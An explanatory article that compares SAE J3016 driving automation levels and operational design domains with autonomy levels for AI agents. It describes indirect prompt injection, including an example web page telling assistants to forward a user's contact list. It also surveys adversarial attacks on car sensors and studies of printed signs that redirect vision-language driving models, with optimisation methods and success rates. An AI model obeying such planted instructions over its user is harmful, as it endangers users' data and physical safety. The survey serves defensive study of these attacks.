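# Driving automation levels and AI agents that read hostile text

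## Driving automation levels, operating domains and software agents

SAE J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (a person does all the driving) to Level 5 (the vehicle does all of it, anywhere a person reasonably could). SAE International, an association of more than 128,000 engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued it in January 2014. The committee started from a shorter scale that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published in 2013, and added Level 5. The April 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has 41 pages of definitions, notes and examples. Its purpose is to give engineers, lawyers and journalists a shared meaning for terms such as "Level 3", and it contains no tests or requirements.

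Software agents, a newer kind of automation, are programs built on language models, which produce text in reply to text. An agent pursues a task by reading inputs and taking actions through tools such as a web browser or an email account. Autonomy levels are one way to indicate how far people can leave an agent alone. Each level is a category for how a system and its user divide the work and the supervision. Several scales for AI agents borrow from J3016. But a car's level holds only under the road, weather and traffic conditions that its maker has specified, while an agent works among web pages, emails and code written by strangers, some of whom want to redirect it.

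### What counts as driving

The J3016 levels cover only part of what people ordinarily call driving. SAE International divides driving into three kinds of effort, following a scheme that J. A. Michon published in 1985. Strategic effort is planning the trip, which means deciding whether, when and where to go and by what route. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, which includes choosing a speed, checking mirrors and deciding when to overtake. Operational effort is making the split-second corrections to steering, brakes and accelerator that an experienced driver makes without thinking.

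The dynamic driving task is the tactical and operational part, performed in real time in traffic. It has six subtasks:

- steering
- speeding up and slowing down
- watching the surroundings, which means detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing to respond
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals

The subtasks of watching and responding are together called "object and event detection and response". They account for most of the difference between the lower levels and the higher ones.

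The dynamic driving task does not include choosing the destination. Someone who enters an airport as the destination in a Level 5 car hands over the whole task but still decides where to go. SAE International applies this distinction even when software does some of the planning. A navigation program that picks the route partly automates a strategic decision, but the decision still counts as the user's. In a ride-hailing or delivery fleet, software may also select the destinations, and the purposes of the trips then belong to the dispatcher or the dispatching company.

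J3016 makes the same distinction for remote help. If a driverless car cannot find a way past unannounced roadworks, a person elsewhere may send it a new path, and this "remote assistance" can include revised goals. Sending the car to a different destination is a separate function, dispatch, even when the same employee does both jobs. For cars, the distinction can seem like a formality, because usually nobody doubts who chose the destination.

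### Five questions and six levels

The levels apply to individual features, such as adaptive cruise control or automated parking. One car may have a Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and a Level 4 valet-parking feature. Its level at any moment is that of the feature the user has engaged. The term "a Level 4 car" is therefore imprecise unless the car has only one feature.

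Five questions settle which level a feature gets:

1. Does it control either steering or speed on a sustained basis?
2. Does it control both at the same time?
3. Does it also perform object and event detection and response?
4. Does it also perform the fallback, which is the response when something fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions its maker designed for?
5. Does an operational design domain limit it?

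A "no" to the first question means Level 0. Each further "yes" moves the feature up one level until Level 4. The last question separates Level 4 features, which have a limited domain, from Level 5 features, which have no such limit. The table shows who does what at each level.

| Level | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
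| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who stands ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The word "sustained" excludes much familiar equipment from driving automation. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with only that feature is at Level 0. Old-fashioned cruise control is also at Level 0, because it holds a speed without reacting to the vehicle ahead.

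The largest change in a person's role comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road for events it cannot recognise. At Level 3 the system watches the road. The levels describe the roles the maker intended, so a driver who stops paying attention at Level 2 is still the driver. SAE International rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 because the levels are meant to make clear who has which job, and a fraction would blur that.

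### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

The fourth question concerns fallback, which is the response to a failure that prevents the system from doing its share of the driving, or to an exit from the domain. J3016 treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and a system that can perform the first cannot necessarily perform the second.

At Levels 1 and 2, when the feature disengages, the driver, who should already be supervising, takes over the rest of the driving task. Level 3 depends on a "fallback-ready user", who need not watch the road but must be able to drive and must notice an alert. SAE International gives the example of a feature that drives in freeway traffic jams and reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. The feature issues a request to intervene and continues driving for at least several seconds, and the user takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage.

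At Level 4, no one has to be ready to take over. For example, when a driverless vehicle operating within a bounded city centre has a system failure, it turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons emergency assistance. It has then reached a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the vehicle may stop on the shoulder, in its current lane or back at the depot. The car at the crash scene didn't need to reach this condition because it was still working, so the user could take over and drive on.

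A driving feature qualifies as Level 4 only if its maker can promise a safe stop in every case that calls for one. Some features can park the car only when there is an empty shoulder beside it, so they remain at Level 3. The distinction between Levels 3 and 4 evidently confused readers, since SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists clearer language about it first among the changes in that year's edition.

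In September 2026, SAE International replaced the 2021 text with a new edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). It keeps Levels 0 to 5 but gives them plainer labels. The label for Level 3, formerly "Conditional Driving Automation", now states that the system drives within set conditions and that a person must take over after an alert or an obvious fault in the vehicle. SAE International warns that these labels are not the definitions, and states that the document is not a safety standard. The scope is still defined in terms of the dynamic driving task and the fallback, and the level still applies to the engaged feature. The International Organization for Standardization, which prepared the 2021 text jointly with SAE International, has been revising its own version since August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related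 to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, by Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), discusses how the scheme has evolved and the objections to it. Any scale for AI agents published before September 2026 borrowed from the older wording.

### The operational design domain

The operational design domain, or domain for short, is the set of operating conditions for which a maker designed a feature. SAE International says these conditions include, but are not limited to, environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.

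A driving automation feature has a single operating domain made up of many variables, and it works as designed only while all of them are within bounds. One example feature operates a vehicle only on freeways with fully controlled access, in low-speed traffic, in fair weather, and on well-maintained road with good lane markings and no construction. Another example is a driverless truck that collects parts at a seaport and delivers them to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its domain is the port and the roads on that route, in daytime. The truck is outside its domain after dark even if it is on the right road, as is the freeway feature in bad weather even if all other conditions are met.

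The boundaries of an operating domain are somewhat flexible in practice. For example, a Level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines can cross a short stretch where they have worn away by relying on a digital map and the position of the vehicle ahead. J3016 does not automatically count this as leaving the domain. If the lines are missing for longer, the feature asks the user to take over. By definition, every Level 3 or 4 feature monitors its own limits while engaged and will not operate outside them, whereas at Levels 1 and 2 the driver has to judge whether using the feature makes sense.

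A usage specification combines a driving automation level with the domain in which it holds, such as "Level 4 at low speeds in designated urban centres". The level alone is incomplete, and adding the domain makes it useful to a buyer or a regulator. SAE International insists on both because level and domain vary independently. Driverless airport shuttles have run for decades on enclosed courses where physical barriers keep everything else out, and these simple surroundings allow them to qualify for Level 4. A Level 3 feature for open roads with mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower level.

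Level 5 has no domain restriction, but the vehicle only has to manage roads and conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage. In a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road, it may pull over and wait.

### How a software agent works

An agent runs in a loop of reading, deciding and acting. For example, a user might ask an agent to find a room for a twenty-person meeting and email the venue. A program around the language model assembles a text containing standing instructions from the operator (whoever built or runs the service), the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model reads this text and writes a next step, such as a web search. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes another step, perhaps to open one venue's page, and the program adds that page's contents too. The loop continues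 until the model writes a final answer or the program stops it.

Each action therefore gives the agent more text to read, most of it written by people the user has never met. Untrusted input is anything an agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written or altered. A venue's web page is untrusted input even if the user asked the agent to read it, and so is an incoming email or a comment in downloaded code. The term describes who had access to the text, and most such text is honest.

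Prompt injection is text that someone places in an agent's input so that the agent will obey it as an instruction. It is "indirect" when the text is in material the agent reads while working, such as a venue's web page with a line telling AI assistants to forward the user's contact list to some address. The attack is possible because the model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text.

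A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they can reach and how much effort they can put in. For the meeting-room agent, the attacker might be a stranger who can edit one web page, cannot access the user's mailbox and has an afternoon to work on the attack. An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack until it works. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. If 3 attempts in 100 get the contact list sent, the rate is 3%.

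Provenance is the record of who wrote a piece of input and who could have changed it. Information-flow control is a defence that tracks where data came from and blocks actions not allowed for data from that source. It could let the agent summarise the venue's page but stop the agent from sending the contact list to an address found only on that page.

### Where the comparison strains

The first half of a usage specification, the automation level, is easy enough to write for the meeting-room agent. If the agent searches, compares and sends the email with no one checking, and can also deal with its own failures, something like Level 4 seems fair. The second half, the operating domain, is harder. The obvious entries are the websites the agent may visit, the languages it can read and the tools it may use, which resemble the truck's port and route. These entries leave out who wrote the text on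 those websites and what the writers want.

J3016's list of conditions is open-ended, so a carmaker could in principle include "no one is trying to mislead the vehicle" in a domain. None of the example domains in the 2021 edition includes such a condition. They cover weather, light, speed, road type and location, which is mostly reasonable for the truck. Fog can defeat its sensors, but fog does not adapt when engineers improve the cameras. A person who writes to an agent can adapt, by finding out what the agent resists and trying something else.

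J3016's exclusion of the destination also has practical consequences for software agents. If the agent books a room for twelve instead of twenty, it has done the user's task badly, which is roughly the kind of failure that levels and fallbacks are meant to address. If it obeys the line on the venue's page, it may carry out every step competently, including sending the contact list to the specified address, but for a purpose that a stranger chose. J3016 by definition leaves the choice of purpose to the user or dispatcher, and no level, not even Level 5, describes how well a system keeps to that purpose.

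The driving automation levels divide work between two parties, the system and its user. An agent scale that copies them applies this division where third parties can also give the system orders. This leaves open whether an autonomy level is still informative to users, and what an agent's operating domain would have to specify about the people who can write to the agent.

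## What driving standards assume about other people on the road

A vehicle's domain includes traffic, so carmakers already have to describe the people around the vehicle. They describe the number and kinds of people, but not what those people might want. This omission has done little harm on roads so far, mostly because attacking a car is awkward and risky.

### What a domain contains in practice

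J3016 defines the operational design domain in one sentence, and SAE International acknowledges that it gives less detail about operating conditions than about the roles of system and user. Two later documents supply that detail. Khastgir (2020) wrote the first, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, for the British standards body BSI. It is a checklist that engineers usually call PAS 1883, and it informed the second, the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, 2023). PAS 1883 is now a guide to using the international standard, BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025).

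Both documents sort conditions under three headings. Scenery is whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions are weather, light, airborne particles and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the vehicle and the traffic around it.

The entries can be detailed. Khastgir separates cracks, potholes, ruts and swells in the road surface, and gives volcanic ash its own entry. Light rain is less than 2.5 millimetres an hour and a cloudburst is more than 100. Entries can also depend on one another. In an example from ISO, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A maker could set the boundary at two minutes of heavy rain.

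Khastgir also includes the domain of a real trial, which the Capri project held away from public roads at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The domain's main entries were as follows.

| Condition | What the Capri domain allowed |
|---|---|
| Place | Space shared with pedestrians and cyclists; no public roads or parking areas |
| Surface | Cracks, swells and wet ground; no ice, flooding, potholes or ruts |
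| Weather | Wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light or moderate snow |
| Light | Day, night, cloud and artificial light |
| Other users | Vulnerable road users, animals and non-motorised traffic |

This domain includes the pedestrians in the park, but it has no entry for whether they will step in front of the vehicle to see how it reacts.

The full checklist has no such entry either. Khastgir describes traffic by its density, volume and flow rate, the types of road user, and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. ISO defines a "traffic agent" as anyone who uses a road, including the pavement beside it, so a person who comes to slash a robotaxi's tyres is a traffic agent. Under another ISO rule, if a maker names a zone as part of the domain, everything inside the zone belongs to the domain unless the maker explicitly excludes it. Read literally, this rule means that a robotaxi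 with a city centre as its domain should cope with the vandals there too. The wording allows that reading, though the committee surely didn't intend it.

Test scenarios specify how other road users behave. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, is developing a machine-readable format for domains. In its scheme, a domain might contain a single-lane road with passenger cars on it, and adding what those cars do makes it a scenario. ISO makes the same distinction and allows testers to pick "undesired behaviours" for other road users. A maker could therefore test a car against someone who keeps jumping out in front of it, but that test would be the maker's choice, and a buyer could not learn about it from the domain.

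Intentions would be hard to add to a domain, for a reason that is easiest to see in formal terms. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, treats the world a vehicle might meet as a set of attributes, each with a range of possible values. A domain specification is then a list of statements that compare an attribute with a value. Shakeri's example has three:

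- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

Each statement is true or false at a given time and place, and the vehicle is inside its domain while all three are true. No sensor can evaluate a statement like "Pedestrian intends to block the car = false", even though it fits the same format. ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute, and the vehicle or its dispatcher must be able to compare the domain with current conditions. A person's malice, unlike rain, doesn't meet these requirements, at least until the person acts on it.

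### No attacker in J3016

The April 2021 edition of J3016 has no threat model. SAE International names three "primary actors" in driving: the human user, the driving automation system, and the vehicle's other systems and components. The standard treats people outside the vehicle mainly as objects and events that the user or the automation system has to detect. None of the failures in its examples is caused deliberately; they include a burst tyre, a faulty camera, a faulty radar and a loss of electrical power.

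The phrase "misuse or abuse" appears in a note about monitoring the user. It refers to misuse by the car's own user, for instance someone who has grown complacent and relies on the system too much. SAE International considers such monitoring useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, because a Level 4 car can reach a minimal risk condition without the user's help.

J3016 comes closest to addressing outside influence in its definition of a remote driver, which excludes anyone who "merely creates driving-relevant conditions" that the car senses, such as a motorist who flashes the headlamps to encourage overtaking. These people can change what the car does, but they have no role in J3016's scheme. No one in its examples is trying to deceive the car.

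The published scope of the September 2026 edition keeps SAE International's three primary actors. This is not a defect in a document that only defines terms, but problems start when someone treats an automation level as a safety assessment.

### How the car industry divides the work

Carmakers deal with hazards under other documents, each covering different causes. For example, if the wiring fails in a camera that reads speed-limit signs, the relevant standard is ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

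A camera may work exactly as designed and still miss a sign because the sun is low. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from such "functional insufficiencies", which are omissions in the specification or equipment that doesn't perform well enough. It applies to systems at Levels 1 to 5 that need a good picture of their surroundings, and it also covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee.

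If an intruder breaks into the car's software and changes the camera's output, two further documents apply. ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, covers cybersecurity engineering for a vehicle's electronics. UN Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system before new vehicle types can be approved in countries that apply it.

ISO 21448 explicitly excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, "cybersecurity threats", and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which ISO calls "feature abuse". ISO is preparing a second edition, and the summary on its project page, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, has the same exclusions.

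If someone sticks tape on a speed-limit sign, the car's camera has no fault, so ISO 26262 doesn't apply. UN Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and nobody has touched the car's electronics. "Feature abuse" doesn't fit well either, because the person with the tape isn't using the car. A cybersecurity team could still take on the problem by treating the camera as an interface that an attacker can reach. A team working under ISO 21448 could also take it on, since they already have to consider signs that are dirty, faded or half hidden by a branch. Because the rules leave room for either team to handle the problem, each could reasonably leave it to the other.

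Some defences work whatever the cause. A car that checks each sign against a stored map will catch both the faded sign and the taped one. But engineers have to estimate the two risks differently. In the analysis set out in ISO (2022), they look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that expose a weakness, and then judge whether the system's response is acceptable. When the cause is natural, a rare condition poses much less risk. Dirt that makes a 3 look like an 8 might appear on one in many millions of signs, but a person with tape can create the same effect on the first try and choose the sign where it does the most damage.

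False radio signals are easier to assign because UN Regulation 155 lists forged satellite-navigation messages among its example threats. That makes them the cybersecurity team's responsibility, even though the attacker never opens the car. Khastgir also allows a domain to include radio interference, such as that from roadside emitters, but that entry records only the interference's strength, not whether it is deliberate.

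### Fooling the sensors

Researchers have repeatedly shown that people can mislead a car by changing what it perceives. For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. They tested only the classifier, not whether a car would brake.

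Other teams used production cars. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab put a few small stickers on the road and made a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the oncoming lane. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the car began to speed up. McAfee found that a newer version of the camera didn't make the mistake.

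False signals can also fool driving systems. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, added false pulses to the input of lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They made Baidu's Apollo driving software detect an obstacle that wasn't there in about 75% of attempts. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, used false GPS signals against a system that cross-checks GPS with other sensors to defend against such attacks. They timed the attack for moments when the other sensors were uncertain. In simulations based on recorded drives, it pushed the vehicle off the road with at least 97% success and into the wrong lane with at least 91.3%.

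Newer work targets driving systems built on vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed a paint pattern to cover the whole surface of a car and be seen by other vehicles. They rendered the painted car in simulation, compared the model's internal representation of it with that of an ordinary car, and adjusted the paint to increase the difference. The pattern contains no words and is meant to confuse the model whatever question the user has asked.

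The pattern succeeded against a driving model named Dolphins 78% of the time on planning, 56% on predicting what would happen next and 28% on perception, averaging 54%. The best earlier method averaged 24%. Random paint never worked, which suggests that a car will very rarely encounter such a pattern by accident. These were errors in the model's written output, and the tests did not involve driving a real car.

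How Kong and colleagues improved the attack is perhaps more informative than its final score, because an adaptive attacker works the same way. Early versions often failed when the simulated camera viewed the car from an angle of 22.5 degrees, so the researchers trained on that angle three times as heavily. The pattern was also weaker at 10 metres than at 5, so they added enlarged crops of the images.

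### Stopping robotaxis

All of those attacks came from researchers. Robotaxis in service have faced much cruder hostile acts. Police in Chandler, Arizona, documented at least 21 incidents involving Waymo's test vans in the two years to late 2018. People threw rocks and slashed a tyre, and one man pointed a gun at a van with a safety driver inside.

In July 2023, a San Francisco group named Safe Street Rebel publicised a way to immobilise driverless Waymo and Cruise cars by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. The car stays where it is until someone removes the cone. In February 2024, a crowd in the city's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo car and set it on fire. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned at least five more, and Waymo suspended service in the affected area.

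In 2025, about 50 people in San Francisco ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at once as a prank, according to its organiser, the software engineer Riley Walz. The cars drove there competently and waited for passengers who never got in. Each order was valid on its own. In J3016's terms, the problem arose in dispatch, not in the driving.

A rate can't be calculated from these incidents because nobody has matched a full count of them to the number of trips. They do show that the most people on the street can usually do to a robotaxi is stop it or wreck it. Getting it to go where an attacker chooses is much harder. The cone works because stopping is the cautious response when the car can't make sense of something. A minimal risk condition protects people from a crash, but it also takes the car out of service, which is what some protesters want.

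Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that even without hostility, ordinary pedestrians will exploit cautious cars out of self-interest. He modelled a crossing as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver each want to go first, and a collision is the worst outcome for both, but much worse for the pedestrian. Pedestrians often wait, even where they have right of way, because the driver might be distracted, drunk or aggressive.

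In a simplified version of the calculation, b is what a pedestrian gains by crossing now, c is the harm from being hit, and p is the chance that the car fails to stop. Crossing is worthwhile if b is greater than p × c. If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as the wait, the pedestrian should cross only when p is below 1 in 100,000. Many human drivers don't meet that standard, but a driverless car with a reputation for always stopping might. If it does, any pedestrian can step out in front of it, and it will move slowly through a busy city.

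Millard-Ball thought this might make driverless cars less attractive to buy, but he also saw a possible benefit, which was that it might push city neighbourhoods towards walking. His prediction comes from a model, and real pedestrians also follow habit, manners and the law. They may also trust the car less than he assumed. Still, the prediction gives reason to doubt that people on the road will go on behaving as they do now, because some of their good behaviour depends on fear of human drivers.

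### Why roads stay mostly cooperative

Tape and cones work easily, but such acts aren't more common, partly because there is little to gain. A person who makes a stranger's car brake may get some amusement or make a political point, but rarely makes any money. Several other things also deter people, though some are weaker deterrents than they seem.

One restraint on attackers is the danger to themselves. Anyone who steps into traffic or stands beside a moving car may get hurt, and a false lane marking can send a car towards the person who painted it. Millard-Ball argues that this restraint weakens as driverless cars get better at avoiding people, because obstructing them becomes safer.

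Legal risk should deter people more reliably, because damaging a car or a road sign is a crime in most places and a robotaxi's cameras record whoever approaches it. The law offers less protection against crowds, as in Chinatown and Los Angeles, where it's hard to tell who did what. It also does less to deter acts that are barely illegal, such as ordering a taxi and not getting in.

The effort needed per vehicle also matters. To stop a hundred cars, protesters need a hundred cones and people to place them. An altered sign affects every susceptible car that passes, but only on that road and only until someone repairs it. When thousands of cars run the same model, an attacker who finds one pattern that fools it could reuse that pattern against all of them. Kong and colleagues designed their camouflage to carry over to models with a similar structure, though someone would still have to paint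 a car and drive it around.

The last restraint, and probably the strongest, is physical presence. A person has to go to a sign to put tape on it, which rules out nearly everyone in the world who might like to try. Someone who plants text for software agents can do it from another continent. Roads have this protection only as long as cars rely on things nearby. Khastgir notes that some driving systems already depend on positioning signals or on control commands that a dispatcher sends by radio. Walz's 50 participants needed only a ride-hailing app to summon the cars, and they could have placed the same orders from home.

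## How roads give vehicles instructions

Drivers take instructions from strangers on every trip, for example by stopping at stop signs. Like a software agent, a self-driving car therefore both perceives its surroundings and receives instructions from them. These instructions cause little trouble because they have safeguards that most text on the internet lacks, but some of those safeguards weaken once a car uses a model that can read.

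### The officer with the loudspeaker

In a note to its definition of a remote driver, SAE International's J3016 gives the example of a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a particular stop sign. The officer uses ordinary language to change what the car should do, but doesn't steer or brake, so J3016 doesn't class the officer as a driver. It treats a motorist who flashes the headlamps the same way.

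J3016 lists traffic signs alongside lane markings and other vehicles as "external events", which are situations that call for a response. It therefore puts a stop sign in the same category as a lorry pulling out, even though only the sign is an instruction. This grouping works well enough for a stop sign, because the system only has to recognise it and stop.

The loudspeaker instruction is harder to follow because the car has to work out that a police officer is speaking, which sign the officer means, and that the officer outranks the sign. In J3016's examples of emergency workers redirecting traffic, the feature is at Level 3 and asks a person to take over, but a Level 4 car can't rely on anyone to do that.

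*When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes automated vehicles that drove through emergency scenes, blocked them or failed to comply with police gestures. It also cites a review by the testing company TÜV Süd, which found that some commercial robotaxis can now respond to traffic police. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) reports tests of vision-language models on two collections of traffic gestures, one acted and one recorded on real roads. The models, which had no special training on gestures, did not interpret them reliably enough for safety-critical decisions. The failures in these accounts all involve genuine orders that the car or model missed or misread, not orders from impostors.

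### Why road instructions stay manageable

Official road signs use a small vocabulary. In the United States, the federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices standardises their shapes, colours and wording, and many other countries follow a 1968 convention signed in Vienna. A carmaker can therefore collect pictures of every common sign and decide in advance how the car should respond to each. Conventional sign-reading software assigns each sign it detects to one of a fixed number of classes. Tape on a sign can cause the software to choose the wrong class, as when a 35 speed limit was read as 85, but the result is still one of the existing classes, which don't include commands that nobody anticipated.

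In the United States, only a public authority can approve a traffic sign beside a public road. Drivers can't check who put up a particular sign, so they mostly infer it from where the sign stands. A metal sign on a post at a junction is probably genuine, because faking one takes effort and is illegal. A good fake stop sign would still stop most cars, whether a person or an automated system was driving.

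Most signs require only a manoeuvre, such as stopping, giving way or slowing down. A closed road forces a new route and may even make the destination unreachable that day. But no sign can replace the destination that the user or dispatcher chose, which limits how much a false sign can change the purpose of a trip. It does not limit the harm a false sign can do, because a car that runs a junction can kill someone wherever it is going.

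Remote assistance gives someone outside the car more influence, and the car has better reason to accept it. In one of J3016's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. A passer-by could give the same advice, and might have a better view. However, J3016 counts the remote assistant as a user of the vehicle and lists the job among fleet operations. The assistant would normally work for the operator or a contractor and reach the car through a channel the operator controls. The car can accept the assistant's message because of where it came from, but it could judge a passer-by's advice only by the words and the person's appearance.

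### Cars that can read

A vision-language model has no fixed list of signs, and any words in the images it receives can affect what it writes in reply.

Carmakers have good reason to want this, because roads have many instructions outside the official vocabulary, such as handwritten detour notices and parking signs with complicated hours. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, shows a model answering that a car may park in a certain spot for up to an hour at 4 pm on a Wednesday.

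These models also seem to resist some older attacks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that they are strongly robust to previously unseen kinds of sign tampering. The paper proposes using a language model's descriptions of signs to train a small conventional sign reader, to pass on part of that robustness. The finished reader runs without a language model, so it still sorts signs into a fixed list of classes and can't follow instructions written on a poster.

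A car that uses the full model while driving loses that protection. Anyone who can put words in front of its cameras can send it a message in any language and on any subject. This is indirect prompt injection through a printed sign instead of a web page.

### Signs written for the model

Holding up a sign is often not enough to change what a driving system does. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, showed pictures of a car waiting at a crossing to a driving system built on GPT-4o. When a person in the picture held a sign with an instruction to go, the system still stopped for the pedestrians. When the researchers changed only the colours of one such sign, the system directed the car to drive on.

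The researchers automated the search for signs that work. One language model proposed short commands, the researchers pasted them into driving images, and the target model's answers guided the next proposals. This produced about ten promising phrases. A second program then tried combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour across many images at once, concentrating on those that succeeded most often. The researchers assumed an attacker who can't see inside the target model but can query it and knows its standing instructions.

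The driving test used DriveLM, a research method that gives a model six camera views and a series of questions before asking what the car should do. On images not used in the search, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action 81.9% of the time with GPT-4o and 51.3% with InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model. Without a sign, the rates were 2.1% for GPT-4o and 33.1% for InternVL, so the signs added about 80 percentage points for GPT-4o but only about 18 for InternVL.

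Burbano and colleagues also printed the signs and tested them on a small robot car with another robot car parked in its path, so the correct action was to stop.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the parked car | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one reply, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. The model had detected the obstacle but gave the sign more weight, which is a different failure from misreading a stop sign covered in stickers.

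*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with less information. The attacker doesn't know what the user has asked and can't query the deployed system, but does know the model's name. In a small trial, text addressed to the model by name worked on all four models tested, but never worked when the name was wrong. The researchers therefore wrote commands that used the name, selected those that a separate model could read most reliably, and put them on ordinary objects such as paper bags.

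In simulated streets and buildings, the attack success rate across ten models ranged from 16% to 98%, depending on the model and the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the hardest to redirect, at 16% to 35%. On a small camera-equipped vehicle that followed navigation instructions, six models had rates between 80% and 98%. An attack counted as successful if a target word appeared in the output. This test is loose for question answering, because a model might mention the word while describing the sign. It is stricter for navigation, where the model was supposed to choose from six actions.

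The distances were short. The rates were between 81% and 99% at one metre but fell to between 5% and 36% at five metres, mainly because the text became too small to read. A car at 50 km/h covers five metres in about a third of a second. However, an attacker could print larger letters, since a billboard 50 metres away can fill as much of the image as a paper bag five metres away.

Ling and colleagues also tried defences. Masking all text in the image worked best, but it would remove every street name and detour notice. Masking only suspicious words kept more useful text but let more attacks through.

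### Obeying the right signs

Both of those studies treat the sign as an attack, so a model that ignored every sign would get a perfect score, even though it would also drive into roadworks. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measure both obeying hostile signs and ignoring genuine ones, a problem they call "trust boundary confusion".

Three example road scenes each include a sign that reads "TURN RIGHT". In the first, the sign directs the car around a roadblock. In the second, it is for something irrelevant to the trip, such as parking. In the third, an attacker has placed it to send the car off a cliff. The camera image doesn't show who put the sign there in any of the three scenes.

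A model can err by ignoring a valid sign of this kind, which Chang and colleagues call failing closed, or by obeying a false one, which they call failing open. The names are slightly misleading, because in security "fail closed" usually describes the cautious choice, whereas here it can cause a collision.

The researchers formally define an instruction in the scene as helpful if following it gives a plan that meets the safety constraints, even if the plan overrides the user. An instruction is misleading if following it makes the plan depart from the user's request or break a safety constraint. Taken literally, these definitions overlap. If a user says "drive forward" but a genuine sign marks the road as closed, stopping is safe but departs from the request, so the sign is both helpful and misleading. In their experiments, the researchers avoided this problem by labelling the instructions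 in advance and checking them by hand.

The three road scenes were only an illustration. The main experiments involved editing pictures and handling household objects. In the object tasks, a user might ask for a credit card to be put on a shelf, while text in the image gave either a genuine warning or a harmful alternative. The researchers checked whether the model's plan ended up closer to the text in the image than to the user's request.

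Most of the seven models they tested could read the added text more than 80% of the time. The table shows how often each model followed the two kinds of text, with and without the defence Chang and colleagues propose.

| Model | Misleading text followed | Helpful text followed | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
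| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek had perfect scores on attack success rate, but they also ignored at least 96% of the helpful text, so they probably resisted the attacks because they disregarded most text in the image. Chang and colleagues write that most models responded more to misleading text than to helpful text, especially in the object tasks, but in these figures only Claude did.

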